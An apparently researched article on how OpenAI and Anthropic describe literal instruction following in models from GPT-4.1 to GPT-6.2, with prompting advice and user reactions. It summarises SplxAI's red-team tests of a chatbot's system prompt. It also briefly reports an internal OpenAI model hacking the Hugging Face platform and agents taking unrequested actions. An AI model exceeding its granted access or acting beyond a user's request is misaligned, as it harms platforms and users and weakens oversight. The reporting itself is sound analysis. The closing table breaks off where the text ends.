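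SplxAI suspected that the cause was GPT-4.1's preference for explicit instructions, which would make it easier than GPT-4o to direct to a specific task but harder to keep from doing other things. A developer can easily describe the one job a chatbot should do, but the list of things it shouldn't do is far longer. According to SplxAI, GPT-4o inferred much of that list, while GPT-4.1 needed it spelled out. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that GPT-4.1 was easy to use for specific tasks but that "explaining 'everything else' explicitly is very hard".

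If a prompt bans only poems and recipes, a literal model may indeed help with homework. But a developer doesn't have to list every unwanted act. One sentence can name the permitted topics and forbid all others, and a literal model should apply it to homework as readily as to poems.

SplxAI's original prompt already contained something close to that sentence. It told the chatbot to decline off-topic conversations, gave it wording for the refusal, and included a Formula 1 question as an example of what to refuse. A model that took these instructions literally would have refused the trivia questions, so GPT-4.1's answers to them look more like a failure to follow instructions than a literal reading of them.

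SplxAI could reply that the rule was vague and badly placed. It was the seventh of 15 directives and relied on phrases like "stay relevant". The company also wrote a prompt from scratch, which worked much better. That prompt named the permitted financial topics and stated the restriction near the beginning and again at the end. This supports OpenAI's advice to be specific, but SplxAI also changed many other things and didn't try the new prompt on GPT-4o, which might have improved as well.

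The new prompt may also have made the chatbot worse at its job. SplxAI calls the chatbot a financial adviser, but the prompt forbids discussing "medical, legal, or financial advice", so a literal model might turn away genuine clients. The wording probably comes from OpenAI's NewTelco prompt, where the rule suited a phone company. SplxAI's attacks wouldn't have revealed this problem, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass them all. The company acknowledges that it concentrated on security and that a real product would need separate tests of ordinary performance.

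There are other reasons for caution. SplxAI sells the platform it used for the tests, and its findings encourage companies to buy more testing. It kept the full set of scenarios private, so outsiders can't repeat the work. For the original prompt, its report gives GPT-4.1 more than twice as many failures as GPT-4o in the summary but three times as many in the main text. The commercial interest doesn't make the result wrong, and SplxAI published all three prompts, so others can check its explanation against them.

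In reply to CyberScoop, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, which gives priority to "severe" harms, and to a 2023 post about reserving some safety commitments for models more powerful than the industry's best. The reply defended how OpenAI decides what to test but didn't address the explanation. A chatbot that answers trivia questions is well below the framework's threshold, but it can still be a nuisance to the bank that runs it.

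Other tests give little evidence that literalness made GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it grouped GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together, according to VentureBeat, and described both as often "somewhat more concerning" than its own Claude models. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it had no obvious reason to favour one OpenAI model over the other.

GPT-4o may also have been unusually resistant to SplxAI's attacks, in which case GPT-4.1 could have looked worse beside it however literally it read its instructions. The company, by then called SPLX, later compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. When both had a prompt strengthened against attacks, GPT-4o scored 97 overall and GPT-5 scored 55. With no system prompt, they scored 29 and 11. In that second test, GPT-5 had no developer instructions to take too literally, so something else must explain at least that part of its deficit.

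## How has Anthropic described literal instruction following in Claude?

Anthropic advertised precise instruction following in 2025 and literal instruction following in April 2026. By June 2026 it was telling developers that a short instruction would usually be enough, and that instructions written for earlier models could make its newest model perform worse. It published few measurements to support these claims.

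### Asking for "above and beyond"

In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that it had trained them for "more precise instruction following than previous generations", and that customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of older models might have to ask for it. In the guide's example, a developer who writes only "Create an analytics dashboard" may get a plain one, so Anthropic suggests adding "Include as many relevant features and interactions as possible."

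OpenAI had given much the same warning about GPT-4.1 that April, though Anthropic did not yet use the word "literal". Anthropic also told developers to explain the reasons for their instructions, because Claude could "generalize from the explanation". *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's general guide in force in December 2026, illustrates this with a ban on ellipses. The prompt it recommends adds that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. With that reason, a model might also avoid other symbols the engine can't pronounce.

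An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* extended the claim of precise instruction following to two smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The larger Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fit this description less well. According to Anthropic, both tend to overengineer software by creating extra files and adding flexibility that nobody requested. So when Anthropic called the next Opus model literal, it was comparing that model with one that often did more than people asked.

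### Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally"

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The release post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, lists instruction following first among its notes from early testing. Anthropic called the model "substantially better at following instructions" and warned that old prompts could now produce unexpected results. It said earlier models had "interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts entirely", whereas the new one "takes the instructions literally". The company advised customers to adjust their prompts and harnesses.

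That description of the earlier models covers both skipping parts of a prompt, which is unreliability, and interpreting it loosely, which may be an attempt to infer intent. Most products should improve when a model stops skipping instructions, but prompts that used to work can break when it stops interpreting them loosely. Anthropic didn't say how much each contributed to the change.

In the post's section on migrating from Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls the new model "a direct upgrade" and names two changes worth planning for. Both concern token use, so a developer who read only that section would have missed the warning about literalness. One of the changes makes long prompts more expensive, because the same text can count as up to 35% more tokens. A 2,000-token system prompt could grow to 2,700 tokens before the developer added any clarifications.

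In a separate migration guide, quoted in the checklist *Model migration anti-patterns*, Anthropic said more specifically that Opus 4.7 reads prompts more literally than Opus 4.6, particularly at lower effort levels, and "will not infer requests you didn't make".

### Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and unstated scope

The effort setting lets developers choose how much work a Claude model puts into a request, from "low" to "max". Lower settings are cheaper and faster. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* repeats the link between low effort and literalness in a section headed "More literal instruction following". Opus 4.8 "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", so developers who want a rule to apply widely have to say so, for example with "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one".

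Suppose a user of the gardening app is drafting a planting calendar and asks the model to bold the sowing month in the tomato entry. A model that generalizes would bold the month for every vegetable. Opus 4.8 may bold it only for tomatoes, which is right if the user wanted tomatoes to stand out but irritating if they meant that entry as an example for the others.

Anthropic recommends literal instruction following for carefully tuned prompts, extracting structured data from documents, and pipelines in which one program passes results to another. In these uses, a model's attempt to guess what would be helpful can cause errors. For example, a program that expects a date in a certain field may fail if the model adds a note explaining the date. Anthropic doesn't claim the same benefit for open-ended conversation.

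The link with effort complicates testing. A developer might write and test a prompt at high effort, then lower the setting after launch to save money. If the guide is right, the same model may then interpret the same prompt more narrowly.

Anthropic's advice on web design contains another example of literal instruction following, although the company doesn't present it as one. Opus 4.8 tends to use cream backgrounds and terracotta accents. Telling it "don't use cream" tends to produce a different fixed palette, which follows the instruction but still leaves the designs looking alike, when the developer probably wanted variety. Anthropic suggests either specifying the colours or having the model propose four directions and letting the user choose.

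Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* has almost the same section on literalness as the Opus 4.8 guide. Both guides also say that the model performs well "out of the box" on prompts written for its predecessor. This is unsurprising for Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.7 was already literal. It is more surprising for Sonnet 5, because the heading in its guide describes the model's behaviour as "more literal", presumably compared with Sonnet 4.6. Perhaps most Sonnet prompts were already explicit enough, but Anthropic doesn't explain.

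### Why a better bug-finder can score worse

The Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 guides both warn that a new model may seem to find fewer bugs when it reviews code. Such reviews are scored mainly on precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports.

Many code review prompts include instructions such as "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick". According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 may respond to such an instruction by investigating the code as thoroughly as an earlier model and identifying the bugs, but leaving out those it rates as too minor to report. As a result, precision typically rises and measured recall can fall.

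Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that some code contains 20 real bugs, 8 serious and 12 minor. An older and a newer model both notice the same 15 of them (7 serious and 8 minor), and each also suspects 5 bugs that aren't real. Both are instructed in the prompt to report only serious bugs.

| | Real bugs reported | False alarms reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, follows the limit loosely | 12 (7 serious, 5 minor) | 4 | 12/16 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% |
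| Newer model, follows the limit closely | 7 (all serious) | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% | 7/20 = 35% |
| Newer model, told to report everything | 15 (7 serious, 8 minor) | 5 | 15/20 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% |

Recall falls from 60% for the older model to 35% for the newer one, even though both detected the same number of bugs. The newer model scores lower because it followed the prompt's instruction to leave out minor bugs. If the test counted only serious bugs, both models would have a recall of 7/8.

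Anthropic therefore suggests asking Claude for every finding, each with an estimated confidence and severity, and filtering the list in a separate step. For developers who want a single step, it recommends replacing words like "important" with a concrete threshold. For example, the prompt could ask Claude to report any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and to omit only matters of style or naming.

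Because the vague version doesn't define "high-severity", the model has to judge which bugs qualify. A model that follows the limit strictly will silently drop any dangerous bug it mistakes for a minor one, which is a more serious risk than a low score. A less strict model might have reported that bug anyway.

Anthropic calls the fall in recall "likely a harness effect, not a capability regression". It reports higher precision and recall for Opus 4.8 in internal tests, but gives no figures. Developers can check whether the old instruction caused the drop on their own code by switching to the prompt that asks for everything and seeing if recall recovers. If it doesn't, the model may really be finding fewer bugs.

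### Anthropic's evidence for the claim

In the Opus 4.7 post, Anthropic describes the model as "substantially better" at following instructions but gives no score and names no test. Readers can't tell whether the phrase refers to a benchmark, a count of prompts that produced different results, or testers' impressions. The next item in the list, on vision, is more specific. It gives a maximum image size and compares it with the limit for earlier models.

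AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's 232-page system card, lists instruction following among the improvements over Opus 4.6. But a general improvement in instruction following would not show that Opus 4.7 is more literal. GPT-4.1's benchmark scores have the same limitation.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 lists an "Instruction following failure" among five examples of how the model falls short of human researchers. A LessWrong commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8*, found it remarkable that most of the examples involved particular lapses, such as fabrication or ignoring a correction, rather than a lack of ability. A model can read instructions literally and still fail to carry one out, but this single example can't show how often that happens.

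The Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 guides describe literalness more fully than the release post, but they report no test of it either. Anthropic could have shown how often each model extended a formatting rule from one item to the next at each effort level. Outsiders could easily have repeated this test.

### How users received Opus 4.7

The blog gu-log (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.7 for instruction following on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7* (Huryn, 2026) found that Opus 4.7 lost on vague prompts but won on coding, creative writing and structured work. Huryn summed up the change by saying that Opus 4.7 had "stopped guessing."

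The votes seem to contradict Anthropic's claim, but they may be measuring something other than how closely a model follows explicit instructions. Someone who types a vague request and gets what they had in mind will tend to vote for that answer, much as InstructGPT's contractors could reward a response that broke a stated limit. A literal model would lose such votes even if it followed every explicit instruction. A worse model would lose them too, so the votes alone are not enough to tell whether a model is literal or simply worse.

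*Opus 4.7 regression or upgrade*, a post on a marketing blog, collected blunter complaints from users, including "Serious regression" and "Doesn't think at all for complex tasks". One user reported switching back to Opus 4.6 because the reviews were so bad, so that decision reflects the reviews more than the model's performance. The post also quoted a developer who welcomed the end of "silent generalisation" as great for pipelines.

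Two weeks after the launch, *Opus 4.7 doesn't forgive sloppy context* (2026) reported noticeably different output quality from the same prompts. It attributed the difference to the new model's lower tolerance for vague, bloated or contradictory instructions. But another developer, thompsongeorge, who already wrote detailed prompts, found that Opus 4.7 reliably followed the explicit directions he added, such as "run the smoke tests after each step".

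These accounts fit Anthropic's description fairly well, since developers were pleased when their prompts were explicit but not when they left gaps. But most of the writers had probably read the description before they tried the model, and Opus 4.7 had changed in other ways too. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* says that it uses tools less often than Opus 4.6, reasons more, and varies the length of its answers with the task. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a review on LessWrong, traced the problems to flaws in adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much hidden reasoning to do. Opus 4.6 had thought for longer in the same places. That would be a better explanation than literalness for the complaint that Opus 4.7 didn't think.

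### Three faults in Claude Code

Many people use the Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. On 23 April, a week after the launch, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three faults that had made the tool worse since early March.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
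| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| New length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the third fault affected Opus 4.7, but it lasted for the model's first four days, when many people were forming an opinion of it. It also affected Opus 4.6, so users who switched back to that model in Claude Code during those days still had the faulty prompt. The first two faults complicate comparisons in the other direction, because people who remembered Opus 4.6 from late March were comparing Opus 4.7 with a product that Anthropic had accidentally weakened.

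None of the faults affected the API, so they can't explain complaints from developers who used Opus 4.7 through it. They also can't explain complaints about work done after 20 April. Complaints from the first four days are nearly useless as evidence about literalness if the writer didn't say how they were using the model.

The third fault was a badly judged instruction. Anthropic had found Opus 4.7 wordy and told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 "unless the task requires more detail". The company tested the change for several weeks and saw no harm. After complaints, its engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the new instruction caused a 3% drop.

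Anthropic found the same 3% drop with Opus 4.6, which it had described as interpreting instructions loosely, so the result doesn't support the explanation that a literal model followed the word limit too strictly. It does show that a prompt can make a product worse while passing the tests its developer chose to run, and few of Anthropic's customers can test for weeks.

### "Too prescriptive" for Fable 5

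In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a more capable model than any it had previously sold to the general public. The company reported that the model was better at following instructions and checking its own work, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

Anthropic's advice on prompts changed more than that suggests. In Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, better instruction following means that developers can steer most behaviours "with a brief instruction rather than enumerating each behavior by name". Left alone, Fable 5 might survey options it won't pursue or explain the cause of a bug at length. A developer could ban each habit separately, but Anthropic says that a short request for brevity works as well. (Its sample of a short request is about 90 words long.)

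The guide also discusses skills, which are files of instructions a model can load for a particular kind of task. It warns that skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. In April, Anthropic had told customers to re-tune prompts that Opus 4.7 might interpret literally. Some customers presumably responded by writing longer and more exact prompts. Two months later, Anthropic advised customers to consider removing older instructions.

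Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) took the same approach to the company's own product in July. Anthropic had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Fable 5 and Opus 5 with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. One old rule told Claude to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. The new prompt tells it to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. The old rule was wrong for some unusually complex code, where a longer comment helps, but Anthropic had kept it because earlier models wrote bad comments without it.

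The claim of "no measurable loss" warrants some caution after the April incident, in which weeks of internal testing missed the harm from a single line. Anthropic then promised broader tests, but the July article includes no scores.

The article replaces the advice "Give Claude rules" with "Let Claude use judgement". Willison (2026) passed on similar advice to let Fable decide when to write automated tests, rather than telling it to test only larger features and skip small changes to wording or design. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) goes further and says that when the prompt doesn't cover something, Claude has to act on "its best guess of what I want". This requires Claude to infer intent, whereas Anthropic had said that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would not infer requests nobody had made.

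### Is Claude still literal?

A brief instruction can work on a literal model if it is general enough. "Warn users about poisonous plants" covers lily of the valley as written, unlike the gardening app's warning about foxgloves. Much of the Fable 5 advice concerns general instructions like this. To that extent, Anthropic is describing a different skill, applying a general rule reliably to many cases, which is compatible with the literalness claim.

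The guides conflict more directly over work that nobody requested.

| Model | Following instructions | Unrequested work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another | Keeps to the request at low and medium effort |
| Fable 5 | A brief instruction steers most behaviours | Occasionally drafts an email or makes a backup that nobody asked for |
| Opus 5 | May take "only report high-severity issues" literally | Can add steps or apply its own view of what the task should be |
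| Fable 5.1 | Responds well to being told what to leave out | May fix nearby code or add more tests than a change needs |

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes a model that can obey a limit to the letter and also widen the task, because a model can take stated limits literally without treating everything the prompt omits as off limits. When working on code, developers had to ask Claude for extras in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 they were asking it to hold back.

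Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* supplies an instruction for making the model more literal. It tells the model to resolve an ambiguous task by choosing the reading that "its wording and the surrounding code most directly support", and to report other problems instead of fixing them. Anthropic says this substantially reduced unrequested additions with no measurable change in task success, but it publishes no figures. The claim suggests that developers could by then make the model more literal through prompting.

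Anthropic's most concrete test of old prompts came in September. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, began with a clean customer service prompt and made six flawed versions, each with one outdated feature. The flaws included an instruction to "verify twice", a demand to "be maximally thorough" and two contradictory refund rules. The company ran all six prompts on Opus 4.8, then ran them unchanged on Opus 5.5, and then ran them on Opus 5.5 again after an automatic audit had cleaned them up.

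Switching models cut costs by about 18%, mainly because of lower prices, and the audit cut them by a further 9%. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points after the audit, for three reasons. Two involved technical faults, and the third involved the contradictory rules. Before the audit, Opus 5.5 had failed to pay refunds that were already due in four cases because it stopped to ask for confirmation. Martin attributes problems of this kind to frontier models following contradictory instructions "more literally", but asking for confirmation could also be a sensible response to rules that can't both hold. The published results average all six prompts, so they don't show whether Opus 4.8 would have paid those refunds.

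The test's other findings are easier to interpret. Opus 5 looked up the order a second time for every refund when told to "verify twice", and ran dozens of needless searches when told to "be maximally thorough". Developers may have written such instructions to make an older model check its work at all, but a newer model follows them literally, which increases the developer's bill.

By December 2026, literalness was less prominent in Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic summarises each model's guide in a table, and only the entries for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 mention "literal instruction following". The Opus 5.5 entry lists effort, progress updates and refusals among the differences from Opus 5. The entry for Fable 5.2, the newest model, includes approvals, "caution that builds up" and prompts designed for earlier models. The entries mostly list changes from one model to the next, so the omission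 of literalness may mean only that it had not changed.

In its general guide, Anthropic still tells developers to ask explicitly for anything beyond what a task strictly requires. The guide also contains a new example of a rule whose wording can defeat its purpose. Anthropic recommends a safety instruction that forbids Claude to initiate any payment. Some companies have a payment tool that does nothing until a person approves the request, but the instruction forbids Claude to use the tool even to submit a request for approval. Anthropic's remedy is to add a separate tool for requesting payments or remove two sentences from the instruction, rather than rely on Claude to recognize that the approval step makes the rule unnecessary.

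For ordinary requests, the guide lets developers decide whether Claude acts or only makes suggestions. A user who asks "can you suggest some changes" may get only suggestions, even if they wanted Claude to make the changes. Anthropic offers developers two ready-made instructions. One tells Claude to infer "the most useful likely action" and carry it out, and the other tells it to make no changes until clearly asked.

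## What have OpenAI and Google said about instruction following since GPT-4.1?

OpenAI has kept advertising better instruction following since GPT-4.1, but its emphasis has changed. In spring 2026 it told developers that GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally. By September it was promoting GPT-6 Astra's understanding of users' intent and giving developers prompts to stop the model from asking too many questions. The evidence here covers only OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether Google says Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 follows instructions literally.

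### GPT-5's scores

OpenAI released GPT-5, a reasoning model, on 7 August 2025. In *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025), the company wrote that GPT-5 "follows instructions more reliably than any of its predecessors". The release post supports this claim with results from three of the five tests that OpenAI had used for GPT-4.1. The GPT-5 system card also lists instruction following among the model's main advances.

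| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge (o3-mini as grader) | 69.6 | 62.3 | 60.4 | 46.2 |
| Internal test (hard) | 64.0 | 65.8 | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| COLLIE | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 65.8 |

GPT-5 scores far higher than GPT-4.1 on all three, but it had the benefit of hidden reasoning. o3 is a fairer comparison because it is also a reasoning model. GPT-5 beats o3 by only 0.6 points on COLLIE, because o3 had already solved nearly all the puzzles.

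On the internal test, GPT-5 mini unexpectedly beat the full GPT-5, and o3 scored below GPT-4.1 even though o3 reasons before it answers. The test may give credit for something that OpenAI trained into the GPT-5 models specifically.

This time OpenAI reported MultiChallenge only with the o3-mini grader. As with GPT-4.1, none of these scores shows how literally the model reads instructions.

OpenAI does make one promise about wording in the post, which is that explicit instructions override verbosity, a new setting that controls how long answers are. A request for a five-paragraph essay should always produce five paragraphs, though they may be short if the developer has chosen low verbosity.

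### Why contradictions do more harm to GPT-5

In OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson (2025) wrote that GPT-5, like GPT-4.1, follows instructions "with surgical precision". They warned that vague or contradictory prompts can therefore harm its performance more than that of other models. If two instructions conflict, GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens trying to follow both, whereas another model might pick one at random. This makes the response slower and more expensive, even if the final answer is fine.

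Their example is a prompt for CareFlow Assistant, which schedules appointments for a healthcare startup. It contains two conflicts:

1. The assistant must never schedule an appointment without the patient's explicit consent, recorded in the chart. But in the most urgent cases, it must assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient.
2. The assistant must always look up the patient's profile before doing anything else. But in an emergency, it must tell the patient to call 911 immediately.

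A human receptionist would resolve the second conflict without noticing it, because they wouldn't stop to look up a file while a caller was having a heart attack. Kotha and colleagues resolved it by adding an instruction to skip the look-up in an emergency.

Their solution to the first conflict is weaker. The revised prompt tells the assistant to assign the slot "after informing the patient of your actions", which they describe as consistent with the consent rule. But informing patients neither gets their consent nor records it in the chart, so a model that follows instructions precisely would still face a contradiction. Rewording the prompt can't resolve this until the startup decides whether urgent patients must agree before the assistant books for them.

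Kotha and colleagues reported that early users had found contradictions in their own prompts and that removing them "drastically streamlined and improved" GPT-5's performance, but they gave no figures. *GPT-5 for Coding*, a page of tips from OpenAI, calls the trouble with vague or conflicting instructions "a side effect" of better instruction following. With GPT-4.1, OpenAI had left open whether literalness was a goal of training or a by-product.

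Emphatic instructions also caused trouble. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a prompt that told older models to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information". GPT-5 already gathers a lot of context by default, so on small tasks the instruction made it search repeatedly when what it already knew would have been enough. After Cursor softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search.

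### When a question counts as a request

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In the system card addendum, quoted by Willison (2025), the company credits GPT-5.1 Instant, a chat version, with "improved instruction following". OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) calls the model "excellent at instruction-following" and says developers can correct most remaining problems by checking for conflicting instructions and being clear.

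The guide also contains a prompt for coding agents that stop too early, with the instruction to be "extremely biased for action". Under this prompt, the model should make the change even if an instruction is somewhat ambiguous. If the user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, it should also do x.

This is very different from reading the user literally. In a coding tool, the user can usually undo an unwanted change. But if the gardening app can place orders and a user asks "Should I cancel my tulips?", an agent with this prompt might cancel them and reply that the bulbs would have arrived too late to plant. It would be following the developer's instruction literally while doing something the user had only asked about.

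OpenAI is more careful elsewhere in the guide, in a sample prompt for a restaurant. The prompt requires the model to call the booking tool whenever a user asks for a table, but it also forbids guessing a name or time and tells the model to ask for whichever is missing. The GPT-4.1 guide had recommended adding this exception to "you must call a tool".

OpenAI's longest example is GreenGather, an agent that plans environmentally friendly events. Its prompt contradicts itself on several points:

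| Subject | One instruction | Another instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Most answers should be about 3 to 6 sentences | Err on the side of completeness |
| Missing details | Make sensible assumptions and proceed | Pause and ask 1 to 3 questions |
| Looking up venues | Always search for events with more than 30 people | Feel free to suggest plausible venues from memory in rough plans |
| Tone | Don't use the first person singular | Occasionally write in the first person |

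OpenAI reports that the agent swung between writing long essays and refusing to plan anything without more information. Its remedy is for the developer to give GPT-5.1 the prompt and a batch of failed conversations, and ask which lines caused the failures. In a second request, the developer asks for small edits to fix them. In OpenAI's sample result, the limit of 3 to 6 sentences applies to simple questions, and complex events get longer answers. OpenAI says the output "might look" like this, and publishes no scores from before or after the edits.

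One of the failures seems to have a different cause. OpenAI says that the agent "occasionally ignored unit rules" by describing a Berlin event in miles and Fahrenheit, but the printed prompt has no rule about units. OpenAI either left the rule out of the guide or blamed the model for breaking a rule that nobody had written. The latter would be an easy mistake to make, because a preference for kilometres in Berlin seems too obvious to write down.

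### Shorter prompts for a literal model

OpenAI had published its advice on GPT-5.4 by mid-March 2026, when ice-ice-bear's *GPT-5.4 Prompt Guide Essentials* (2026) summarised it. In *Using GPT-5.4*, the company claims that the model follows instructions better than GPT-5.2, and says it is especially good at this "when the contract is explicit". The contract is what the prompt requires of the output. OpenAI's sample contract tells the model to apply length limits "only to the section they are intended for", which could prevent a limit on a report's summary from shortening the whole report. The model must still work out which section the writer intended.

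OpenAI wrote in *Using GPT-5.5*, a guide available by 30 April, that the model "interprets prompts in a literal and thorough manner". OpenAI lists this under improved instruction following and treats it as an advantage, because developers can give specific, descriptive instructions when a product needs them. It provides no test result or example to support the description.

OpenAI also advises developers to start GPT-5.5 with "the smallest prompt that preserves the product contract" and test from there, instead of carrying over every old instruction. It explains that earlier models needed more help to stay on track, and that the same help can make GPT-5.5's answers "overly mechanical". The blog gu-log compared a long inherited prompt to a crutch made for the previous model.

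This seems to conflict with Tursio's experience of having to lengthen its prompts for GPT-4.1. But OpenAI mostly wants developers to cut instructions about procedure and keep those about results. A literal model will follow an outdated procedure as closely as a useful one. OpenAI also advises keeping words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions. The table applies this advice to three invented lines from the gardening app's prompt.

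| Old line | What it controls | Likely revision |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer in at most three sentences." | The result | Keep it if the product needs short answers |
| "First name the plant, then list every possible disease, then compare them." | The procedure | Delete it, unless the order matters |
| "ALWAYS ask where the user lives." | A judgement call | "Ask where the user lives if it would change the advice." |

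The third revision makes the model's behavior somewhat less predictable. A developer can test whether a model always asks for a location more easily than whether it asks only when the location matters. OpenAI's own sample prompts for GPT-5.5 also make behavior less predictable by leaving such decisions to the model. One instructs the model to use context and "reasonable assumptions", and to ask questions only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk.

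Deleting lines also has risks. Yang and colleagues found that models meet unstated requirements less reliably than stated ones, and a line that looks like procedure may be the only place where a requirement appears. For example, if another program reads the plant's name from the start of the answer, the model has to name the plant first, and deleting the second line in the table would break the product.

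### GPT-5.6 and the return of intent

In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI lists "intent understanding" among the new features. It says GPT-5.6 can better infer the user's underlying goal and how much work they want, so developers often don't need to prescribe every step. OpenAI had marketed GPT-4.1 differently, presenting less inference as a gain in control.

Both claims can be true. GPT-4o may have inferred intent often and badly, whereas GPT-5.6 may infer it well while respecting explicit limits. OpenAI still asks developers to specify hard constraints, success criteria and which actions need approval. But the guide contains no evidence that GPT-5.6 infers intent better than GPT-5.5. Xu and Wu's comparison of the two models on IFBench doesn't show whether it does, because that benchmark checks only explicit instructions.

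OpenAI offers figures to support its advice on shorter prompts. In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, set-ups with leaner system prompts scored roughly 10–15% higher, used 41–66% fewer tokens and cost 33–67% less. The company doesn't say how many runs it sampled or whether the gain in scores is relative or in percentage points, and it tells readers to treat the ranges as "directional". The figures suggest that long prompts can hurt a coding agent's performance, but they don't show why. An agent with a shorter prompt might do better because it has fewer outdated instructions to follow literally, or just because it has less text to read.

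Its procedure for cutting a prompt is safer than starting from nothing. Developers begin with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same tests after each removal. This should catch the plant-name problem, as long as one of the tests checks the name.

OpenAI also wrote a policy for when GPT-5.6 should act. If a user asks the model to answer, explain, review or plan, it should report back and change nothing. If the user asks it to build or fix something, it should make the changes without asking first, but get confirmation for purchases, destructive actions and anything that would materially expand the task. Under the GPT-5.1 prompt, the model could cancel the tulips when the user had only asked about them, whereas under this policy it should just answer the question.

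### Models that stop and ask

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, nearly two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI promoted "substantial improvements in understanding user intent" in its developer forum notice, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. It also told businesses that Astra was better at following a company's voice and templates.

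*Using GPT-6* explains how Astra is supposed to combine these skills. When instructions leave room for interpretation, it should fill routine gaps from context and ask a question if the answer could change the outcome. If a user of the gardening app asks it to order tomato seeds, it might assume the usual delivery address but ask whether the plants will grow outdoors or in a greenhouse.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra can stop when users expect it to continue, because it is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions. The guide offers several prompts to counter this. One begins with an instruction to "infer the user's intent and task scope". Another includes an instruction to treat "can you..." and "I want to..." as instructions to do the work, and not to stop at an answer like "Yes…". Taken literally, "Can you fix the login page?" is a question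 about ability, so "yes" is a complete answer. OpenAI doesn't report how often Astra answers that way.

Another prompt lets Astra do reversible tasks, and anything the user's instructions strongly imply, without asking permission. A wrong guess about permission can do more harm than a wrong guess about format. Thurrott notes that OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-6 after one of its internal research models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI presents Astra's questions as part of good collaboration and doesn't link them to those safeguards, but some of the questions will catch mistakes. A developer who uses the prompt should check which questions Astra stops asking.

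GPT-6 Astra is also more sensitive to instructions in skills and in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents. An unclear or conflicting line there can make the model pause before it has done much work. GPT-5 reacted to conflicts by reasoning for longer, while GPT-6 Astra may stop and leave the user to resolve them. OpenAI "strongly" recommends auditing the files. It suggests telling the model to quote the line that made it stop, and to distinguish what the line requires from the model's interpretation of it. That could help developers find a bad instruction faster than rereading every file.

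OpenAI kept most of this approach for GPT-6.2, which it released in November. In *Using GPT-6.2*, it warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. It offers a prompt that tells the model to "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. Another prompt limits interruptions to cases such as a significant change in the task, a decision only the user can make, or an action that can't be undone. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

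Stating the assumptions, which the GPT-5.1 prompt did not require, lets users catch wrong guesses. But users have to read them, and even a reversible assumption can take a lot of work to undo. An agent that assumes the wrong currency in the first hour of a long task may have to redo everything after that.

### Is literalness still a selling point?

OpenAI does not market its newest models as literal instruction followers. It does not describe GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 as literal in their guides, and at the GPT-6 Astra launch it promoted the model's understanding of intent. It does use the word in its guides for two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI still promotes instruction following in the broader sense, at least for GPT-6 Astra.

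OpenAI's guides, like Anthropic's, focus on what has changed, so the newest models may still interpret explicit rules as literally as GPT-5.5 does. The table summarises the claims and advice for each model.

| Model | Date | OpenAI's claim | Evidence offered | What users should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
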